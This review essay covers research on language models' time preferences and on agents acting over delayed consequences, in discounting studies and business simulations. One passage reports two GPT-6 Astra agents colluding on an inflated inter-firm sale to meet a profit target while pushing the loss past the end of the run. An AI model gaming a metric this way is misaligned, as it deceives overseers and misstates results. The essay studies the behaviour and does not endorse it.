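A language model has no horizon setting that researchers can inspect. Its training may include a discount factor γ, but γ applies only to rewards within one task, and the model can also pick up attitudes to time from its training text. Researchers therefore use a method that economists have long used on people, asking the model to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later.

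### From choices to a discount rate

Suppose a model chooses $100 today over $106 in a year, but would wait a year for $108. Its switching point is about $107, which corresponds to a discount rate of about 7 percent a year. Researchers find switching points for other delays in the same way and fit a curve through them. The curve is either exponential, with a constant discount rate, or hyperbolic, with a rate that falls as the delay grows.

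Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different tries, they estimated the later sum at which it has a 50 percent chance of choosing to wait. If that sum is $1,250 for a delay of a year, money a year away has a weight of 1,000/1,250, or 0.8. A hyperbolic curve closely matched the answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and an exponential curve matched them poorly. The hyperbolic fit also improved with model size, though the main analysis left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

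Mazeika and colleagues infer that the larger models give considerable weight to the future, but the shape of the discount curve is not enough to show this. A hyperbolic curve with k = 0.5 per month gives money five years away a weight of 3 percent, while an exponential curve that falls by 1 percent a month gives it 55 percent.

### Early models and later ones

The first studies found that models were very impatient. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023), the choices of an early GPT model implied discount rates of roughly 170 to 220 percent a year. At 200 percent, a dollar due in a year is worth 33 cents today. The rate was lower when the researchers asked in languages whose grammar marks the future only weakly. GPT-3.5 was even more impatient. It chose whichever payment came earlier and compared the amounts only when both would arrive at the same time.

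*LLM economicus?* (2024) tested language models on 217 choices, with sums up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years. Every model discounted later money more steeply than people do.

*EconEvals* (2025) tested 16 newer models and found much lower rates. The researchers told each model that it was choosing for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. For the one-year delay, the later sum ran from $101 to $120 in steps of a dollar. They asked each question 20 times, swapped the order of the options in half of the tries, and found the annual rate that best fit each model's answers. The rates ran from 3.8 percent for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models also tended to be more consistent, meaning that a single rate explained more of their choices.

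When the prompt stated the user's interest rate, the 15 models in this part of the test used it to choose correctly 94 to 100 percent of the time.

Erdem and Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, compared seven language models with people in 53 countries on how much money in one year, and how much in ten, would be as attractive as $100 now. The typical model's answers were $105 and $259, while the median answers across all countries and models were $200 and $1,000. The models ranked as more patient than people in almost every country.

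Erdem and Ashok also report that four models had a yearly discount factor above 1, which would mean that money is worth more the later it comes. This does not fit their own data, in which no model's median request was above $110 for one year or below $150 for ten. Under their formula, such answers give a factor between 0.88 and 0.97. The ranking is more believable than those four values because the median answers support it directly.

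### One model, two results

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave models a 27-question test that psychologists use on people. Two small Qwen models, a Gemini model and a Claude model had hyperbolic discount rates one-fifth to one-eighth those of human controls in an earlier study. When the prompt told the Qwen models to answer as heroin-dependent patients, their rates rose by about 1.6 times. Real patients' rates were about twice those of the controls.

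The questionnaire uses fixed sums, so it cannot locate the exact switching point. Rios-Sialer and colleagues raised the later sum in each question, up to 20 times the immediate one, until the model changed its answer. On this test the same two Qwen models were less patient than people. The smaller one, Qwen3-4B, changed its answer on 26 of 27 questions when it replied directly, but on only 10 when it wrote out its reasoning first. In one case it turned down $620 in a week for $31 today, reasoning that money today is useful for immediate needs. When the later sum was $85, it had cited inflation, which would have little effect over seven days.

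Some answers changed when the later sum rose by a single dollar. Any consistent chooser has to switch at some amount, but in one example the model's written reasoning favoured the immediate sum both times and only its final answer changed. The larger model, answering as a patient, once chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had at once, describing the wait as practice in controlling impulses.

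Converting each result into today's value of $100 due in a year shows how far apart they are:

| Study | Who answered | Value today of $100 due in a year |
|---|---|---|
| *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* | An early GPT model | $31–37 |
| *EconEvals* | 16 models choosing for a user | $90–96 |
| Erdem and Ashok | Seven models giving their own preference | $91–100 |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues, questionnaire | Four models | $52–63 |
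| Rios-Sialer and colleagues, search for the switching point | Two Qwen models | $5–13 |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues, comparison group | People | $17 |

The last three rows are rough because they extrapolate from curves fitted to delays of days or months. The fifth row probably understates the models' impatience because it uses median rates and leaves out questions on which the model never switched.

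### Answers that fit no discount rate

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) fitted a surface that gives the chance that a model waits, depending on the length of the delay and the percentage by which the later sum is larger. Under normal discounting, a longer delay calls for a larger premium. For Qwen3-4B, the required premium shrank as the delay grew, as if the model would wait a month for 10 percent extra but a year for only 5 percent. No positive discount rate produces this pattern, whether the curve is exponential or hyperbolic. The larger Qwen3-8B discounted normally, though it hardly discounted over short delays.

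Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a sum of $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years, using 960 prompts for each model. Some prompts set a deadline of one, two or five years. Only the smaller sum would arrive by then, so it was the right answer regardless of how much the model discounted later rewards.

The large commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, chose correctly 95 to 100 percent of the time. Most freely downloadable models of Qwen3-4B's size or smaller did so less than half the time, and Qwen3-4B itself did so 24 percent of the time. A variant of Qwen3-4B scored 50 percent because it nearly always chose the option listed first.

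Rios-Sialer and colleagues think that the Claude models used a simple rule, "under ten years, take the early sum", instead of reasoning about whether the money would arrive in time. Their evidence is that the models switched abruptly at a ten-year deadline, but a model that reasoned perfectly would switch there too, because the larger sum arrives in exactly ten years. Stronger evidence comes from deadlines of 20 and 50 years, where the smaller Claude models' answers depended on the order of the options. Changing the arrival date to seven years would separate the two explanations.

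The order of the options also affected choices in the prompts without a deadline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year sum 94 percent of the time when it came second in the prompt and 17 percent when it came first, so its average of 55 percent does not measure patience. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the ten-year sum more than 90 percent of the time in either order. Even the smallest ten-year sum returns about 18 percent a year, so waiting for it is consistent with the rates in *EconEvals*.

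### Why the results disagree

Model generation explains only part of the difference. The models in *EconEvals* had far lower discount rates than the early GPT model, but results also differ for the same model, as they did for the two Qwen models. GPT-4o had a moderate rate of 6.7 percent in *EconEvals*, and its discounting followed a clear hyperbolic curve in the work of Mazeika and colleagues. In Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, its answers were scattered, and it discounted the future more when the prompt told it to be future-oriented.

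Mazyaki and colleagues gave 12 models a series of choices between earlier and later payments of about 20 cents over a few weeks. Each model was asked only for the number of the first question at which it would choose to wait. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both of which reason before answering, became more or less patient when instructed to. These two also chose later payments when the prompt cast them as an AI or a finance minister, and earlier ones when it described a national disaster. Telling the models that they lived in Iran, Europe or the United States made no consistent difference. Some of the other models gave the same answer every time.

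The other studies also differ in role and phrasing. *EconEvals* asked the model to choose on a user's behalf and told it to think the choice through, while Erdem and Ashok asked for the model's own preference and said that no calculation was needed. A careful adviser might use current interest rates to answer the first question, but the second has no obvious correct answer, since a language model doesn't spend money. *EconEvals* tested one change of wording, the user's name. Across 36 names and six models, the choice of model explained 98 percent of the variation and the name almost none, though a new name is a much smaller change than a new role.

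The sums offered can also affect the rate a study reports. *EconEvals* considered only rates from 0 to 20 percent, so it could not have reported a rate of 200 percent even if a model had one. Its high consistency scores suggest that the newer models' rates did lie within that range. People also discount small sums more steeply than large ones, so a model that imitated people perfectly might give different rates for a 20-cent question and a $1,000 question.

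Rewording a question about delay can change a model's answer. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked five models what payment would make up for a 60-minute delay to a user's appointment, changing only the user's country. Mistral-Large-3 gave continental averages of about $9 to $18 under two wordings, but under a third it gave $25, the highest amount on offer, for all 193 countries.

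### What a choice about money can show

Someone who can earn 5 percent on savings should prefer $100 now to $104 in a year, and someone paying 20 percent on credit card debt should prefer it even to $115 in a year. The *EconEvals* prompt doesn't include the user's savings or debts, so a model whose answers imply a discount rate of 4 or 7 percent may just be using an ordinary interest rate. *LLM economicus?* notes that there is no agreed rational discount rate for money because the rate depends on economic conditions.

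In Ramsey's formula, the discount rate for money combines pure time preference with an allowance for later people being richer. A rate of 5 percent could come from either or both, and a question about dollars cannot show how much comes from each.

The pesticide decision shows why these rates shouldn't be treated as moral ones. Spraying is better at discount rates above about 6.2 percent a year, so the rates of nine of the 16 models in *EconEvals* would favor leaving the field alone, and those of the other seven would favor spraying. But none of the models answered a question about illness, and their rates may reflect text about savings accounts in their training data.

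Money is also a poor measure of welfare when people differ in wealth. In the study by He and colleagues, the model GLM-5.2 priced an hour's wait at about $1 for users in African countries and about $6 for users in European ones, and average income explained more than 80 percent of the variation between countries. These figures may be realistic as wages, but they don't show that an hour matters less to a person in a poorer country.

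Elicitation can still show that a model contradicts itself, ignores a deadline or chooses an option because of its position on the page, and these faults matter whatever the correct discount rate is. It can also show a bank that two models would give the same customer different advice.

### Lives and future people

No published study appears to have asked language models to weigh lives or welfare now against lives or welfare decades later. The nearest evidence comes from *Right vs. Right* (2024), which gave models moral dilemmas between pairs of values. The models favoured long-term over short-term interest in about 84 percent of cases. But both interests in such a dilemma may belong to the same person, so the figure is weak evidence of how models weigh people not yet born. The leading models gave consistent answers only 60 to 80 percent of the time when the researchers reworded the question.

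Mazeika and colleagues asked models about lives, but not about delays. From many paired choices, they calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, although the model may deny this preference when asked directly. The same method could compare dates instead of countries, for example by asking a model to choose between saving 100 people from a fatal illness this year and saving 110 people from it in 30 years, with both outcomes certain. A model with no pure time preference would save the 110. A model that discounted lives at even 3.8 percent a year, the lowest rate for money in *EconEvals*, would count the 110 as about 36 and save the 100.

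## Whether language-model agents act on delayed consequences

A model's answers about money now or later may be a poor guide to what it does when its earlier choices affect its later ones. A language-model agent takes actions one after another, such as searching a database or placing an order, and reads each result before choosing the next action. If such an agent sprayed the field and people later fell ill, there would be three possible explanations:

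- It did not predict that the chemical would reach the wells.
- It predicted the illness, but the prediction did not affect its choice.
- It took the illness into account, but gave it little weight because it would come years later.

An agent that fails to predict the illness needs a better world model, one that ignores its prediction needs a better way of deciding, and one that gives late illness little weight needs a different goal. A researcher could tell these cases apart by first asking the agent for a forecast and comparing it with what happens. If the forecast is right, the researcher could then change only the date of the illness to see whether the agent discounts it. An agent that sprays even when the illness would come this year either ignores its forecast or gives the villagers little weight at any date. Few studies run such checks, so most of the evidence fits more than one explanation.

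### Moves that look good at the first step

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in a world with known rules. The agents answered questions by following links through a network of facts, for example from a film to its director and from the director to a birthplace. The researchers gave each agent a part of the network that always contained the answer, and a given link always led to the same place, so neither missing facts nor chance events could explain a failure.

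For most of the diagnosis they used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and varied only how it chose a link. With the single-step method, it followed the link with the highest immediate score. Beam search kept the eight highest-scoring partial paths. A look-ahead method simulated two steps from each link and compared the totals. Their own planner, FLARE, simulates paths of up to three steps, has a language model compare whole paths, and uses the results to evaluate the first move. It then takes one step and plans again.

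They also marked some first links as traps. A trap scored among the best links at the first step, but following it put the answer out of reach or much further away, while another first link led to the answer.

| Measure | Single step | Beam search | Two-step look-ahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a trap first | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step at which the first mistake came | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
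| Recovered from that mistake | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

When the researchers forced a correct first move, the methods performed equally well, so the differences between them came from the first choice. When the researchers forced a trap as the first move, every method failed. That result is less informative, because many traps by definition make the answer unreachable.

Across four models and two agent frameworks, FLARE raised average accuracy on a set of complex questions from 59.8 percent with the single-step method to 71.8 percent. In one framework, the small Llama model with FLARE scored 73.9 percent, compared with 68.6 percent for the much larger GPT-4o with the single-step method.

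A few steps of look-ahead are not always enough. Wang and colleagues proved that, in some tasks of H steps, a planner that counts k steps and has no terminal value loses at least

Rmax × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋

where Rmax is the largest possible reward and the brackets mean rounding down. In a 100-step task, a planner that counts three steps can miss 24 of the largest rewards. The proof places each reward one step past the planner's limit, as the illness in year 5 is for a four-year search.

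Only the final answer counted, so the agents' mistakes did not come from valuing later results less. But the researchers built the single-step rule themselves, and it computes no later consequences. They treat step-by-step reasoning as equivalent to this rule, although a model that writes out its reasoning can describe later steps before choosing the first. In a simulated household, an agent using FLARE completed 77.8 percent of tasks, and a model that learned by reinforcement learning to reason before acting completed 77.4 percent without a separate search.

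### Agents with an accurate simulator

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use easily available predictions. They gave nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families a tool that copied the current state of a task and showed what an action would do. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in, pushing boxes onto targets and moving objects with a simulated robot arm. The copy followed the same rules as the task, so its predictions were accurate.

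GPT-5 called the simulator at least once in 21 percent of attempts, and the smallest Qwen model did so in 7 percent. Access to the simulator lowered the average success rate of six models, left one unchanged, and raised those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini by one or two percentage points. Llama 4 Maverick used the simulator in nearly every attempt, and its success rate fell from 35 to 27 percent. When the researchers required a simulation before each action, average performance fell on all four tasks.

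Some agents replanned repeatedly without making progress, and others misread the results. Agents also tended to simulate only the move they already favoured instead of comparing several. These failures are evidence that agents can have a correct prediction and not use it well.

The set-up may exaggerate the problem. In Qian and colleagues' procedure, a simulated action uses up one of the agent's limited turns, just as a real action does, so an agent could sensibly skip a simulation of little value. Simulation did raise GPT-5's success rate on the frozen lake from 77 to 89 percent. The researchers did not test Claude or Gemini models, and the newest model they tested was GPT-5.

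### Orders already on the way

Some later consequences need little forecasting because the agent has already set them in motion. In the beer distribution game, a standard business school exercise, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer form a supply chain in which deliveries arrive after a delay. A wholesaler that wants 20 cases and has 8 in stock and 12 on the way needs no more. If it overlooks the 12 on the way, it will order another 12 and end up with too many.

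In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek and GPT models play all four roles in a supply-chain game for 20 rounds. In every condition, the agents reduced their orders less for goods on the way than for goods in stock, as people do in the same game. The researchers call this myopia. But the agents' goal was to minimise total cost over all the rounds, so the pattern points to poor use of information rather than a low weight on later costs. Orders varied less when the firms could see each other's stock levels, and with GPT-5 in every role, the variance fell from 31 to 14.

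### Agents that run companies

Business simulations combine these difficulties, since an agent often must spend money weeks before it sees the results. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave 16 models a fictional software company with $1 million and no customers. Each model's score was its cash after 500 simulated days, and bankruptcy ended a run early. Research projects took days or weeks to improve the product, and mistakes could lose customers much later.

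Only three models finished above $1 million, even in their best of three runs. Claude Fable 5 reached $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 $2.4 million, and each went bankrupt in at least one other run. A fixed-rule program with no language model finished with $15.8 million. The researchers had tried various settings of the rules in the simulator and reported the best one, which gave the program an advantage over agents that had to learn the market as they went. All these results are far below the researchers' rough estimate of the highest possible total, $2.2 billion.

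Each simulated week, Chen and colleagues also asked the agents to forecast their cash four weeks later. Early in the run, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in every run. This suggests that poor prediction explains part of the weaker models' failure. But the comparison covers only five models, and an agent's cash is also easier to forecast when it controls its spending well.

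When the researchers shortened the run to 50 days, every model they tested finished with less cash than it started with, so the length of the simulation was not the only obstacle. A short run leaves little time for early spending to pay off, but an agent that predicted this could have spent less.

Agents in other simulations also often ran out of money before new money arrived. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) had 11 models manage a company's finances for 132 simulated months. Each month, an agent could update the accounts, try to raise money, or do nothing. Money from a successful request arrived one to six months later. A company that has 35 left and loses 10 a month runs out in the fourth month, but a successful request made today brings the money within three months only half the time. Only 16 percent of runs lasted to the end, and one model with 9 billion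 parameters beat a related model with 397 billion. These results can't show whether the failures came from poor prediction or poor use of predictions, because an agent that spent a month raising money could not update its accounts then.

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models run online shops for a simulated year, in which customers' payments took at least nine days to become available. GPT-5.5 went bankrupt on day 17 in two of its five runs, before it could withdraw any revenue. It still had the third-highest average, ¥702,000 from a starting stake of ¥100,000, because its other runs earned so much. Across all models, the shops' bank accounts were overdrawn on 177 days. On 66 of those days, the shop's online wallet held enough to cover the shortfall, so the agent could have covered it with a withdrawal, without forecasting any better.

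### Results from newer models

Three simulations published in the autumn of 2026 include more recent models. Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026), in *CoffeeBench*, had each model run a coffee roaster for 90 days while agents based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other five firms. Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *CEO Arena*, put eight agents in one market for 500 days. *StoreBench* (2026) had seven models run a shop for a year. Each study compared the models with a fixed-rule program or a reference score:

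| Study | Best model | Best result | Fixed rules or reference | Models above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | $15.8 million | 0 of 16 |
| Sugiura and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 profit | $3,163 profit | 5 of 8 |
| Yan and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | $116,940 gain | $47,300 loss | 3 of 8 |
| *StoreBench* | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.976 | 0.764 | 6 of 7 |

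The first row gives the best single run and the others give averages. The best current models can handle delays of weeks or months well enough to beat simple rules in some simulated businesses, though even Sonnet 5.5 earned only about half of what Sugiura and colleagues estimate was possible. The rankings also change between businesses. GPT-5.6 Sol came second in the shared market but sixth of seven in the shop.

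### Losses placed after the end of the run

A good score in a simulation shows only that an agent handled consequences up to the last day. Sugiura and colleagues ran a separate 30-day test in which they told the agents running both roasters, each GPT-6 Astra, to reach a profit target or lose their positions. One agent proposed that the two firms sell each other a kilogram of coffee beans at an inflated price. The other agreed, and they settled on $12,000 for beans that cost about $7.

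Each firm then recorded a profit of almost $12,000, while the beans it had bought stayed in its accounts at $12,000. The loss would appear only when the firm sold the beans, which keep for 60 days, or wrote them off. Each firm had 90 days to pay, and Astra mentioned the delay in its proposal, "with no payment due in this cycle".

Chess programs that gave up pawns to push a loss past the last ply did so unintentionally, because their search stopped there. Astra, by contrast, foresaw the later loss, since it described the delay and planned the trade around it. Its behavior does not show how much it would value later losses if left to choose, because the researchers had set a target that ended on day 30.

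The researchers then reduced the recorded value of unsold goods to recent market prices at the end of the run, which removed most of the profit from such trades. This remedy works like a terminal value. With it, the two Astra agents made inflated trades in one run of three, down from all three, but they found another way to raise each other's profits by selling at the highest price the new rule accepted. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused these trades under either rule. Adding a sentence to the prompt that prohibited fraud or warned of an audit also stopped the inflated trades.

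Customers can lose their value at the end of a run in the same way, because payments after day 500 are worth nothing when only cash on that day counts. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol both let their software companies' customer numbers fall to zero before then. But Fable 5 kept its customers into the final week and finished with more cash, so closing down early was not necessarily good planning even if only the final balance mattered.

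### Memory, software and mistaken beliefs

An agent may also do badly over a long task because it has lost information. Over a simulated year, a model reads and writes more text than it can process at once, so the software around it deletes or summarises older messages. Chen and colleagues cleared the history every simulated week, leaving only the instructions and a file of the agent's notes. In the online shops, 16 of 18 models paid more for repeat orders than they would have if they had paid the same prices in random order. Fan and colleagues give three possible reasons, which their data cannot distinguish: the software had deleted the earlier prices, the agents seldom used their notes, or the models do not learn from experience within a run.

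The software around a model can affect its results. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol earned less from the software company when they worked through the coding tools Claude Code and Codex than through the researchers' simpler program. They also took far fewer actions per simulated day in the coding tools.

Some failures come from mistaken beliefs about the task. In *StoreBench*, Gemini 3.8 Flash claimed in four of nine attempts that a background process was running the shop, and waited. Its average score was about 0.1 in those attempts and about 0.8 in the other five. GPT-5.6 Sol once declared the job finished on day 185 of 365. These failures lower the average score but are weak evidence of how the agents weigh the future.

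A final balance also doesn't show when the money came in. In the vending-machine simulation in *AhaBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 had similar average profits over the year, but GPT-5.4's earnings rose from $5.69 to $7.67 a day while Kimi's fell from $5.89 to $2.86. An agent whose earnings fall may have taken early gains at the expense of later ones or failed to adapt to changes in the market.

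*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) tries to remove one of these confusions. Its agents buy fresh produce for a wholesaler over 90 simulated days. The researchers screened 42 candidate tasks so that the scores would measure adaptation to delayed results rather than skill at reading clues available on the first day. A new conversation starts each morning, and the agent can carry information forward only in its notebook, so a low score could still reflect poor notes.

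METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a "time horizon" for new systems. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) explains that this is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, at which a model is likely to succeed half the time. A model with a time horizon of 20 hours can often finish a long piece of work, but the figure does not measure whether the model considers what happens afterwards. Even an action that takes an agent a second, such as ordering the spraying, could cause illness that lasts for decades.

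### Harm to other people

Very few tests involve delayed harm to other people, and none of the simulations described above do. These simulations score an agent on its own money, profit or shop performance.

Yan and colleagues measure the effects on competing firms by replacing one agent with a fixed-rule program and running the market again. GPT-5.6 Sol earned about $132,000 more than the program did, and its seven rivals together earned $221,000 less than they did against the program. GPT-6 Astra earned $116,000 more than the program, and its rivals earned $350,000 more. These differences cover all 500 days, so they include delayed effects. But taking customers from a rival is normal competition, unlike making someone ill.

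Similarly, in the beer game, when a more capable model replaced one of the three suppliers and the firms could not see each other's stock, that supplier's costs fell but the total cost for the four firms rose.

Research on agent safety comes closer to this question. *JANUS* (2026) concerns hidden risks in long tasks and cites LPS-Bench, which tests safety awareness in agents that plan long tasks on a computer. But an agent can recognise a danger and still give it little weight when the harm is years away and falls on strangers.

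A simulated farm could test this directly. An agent would run the farm for thirty years, with instructions to earn money and avoid harming anyone, and its files would include the hydrologist's report. The researchers would ask it to forecast the effects of spraying, then run four versions of the simulation in which the same amount of harm falls on either the farm's own workers or the villagers, either this year or in year 30. If the agent's forecasts were right and it sprayed only in the two versions with late harm, it would be discounting the future. If it sprayed whenever the harm fell on the villagers, regardless of when, it would be neglecting the villagers' welfare.
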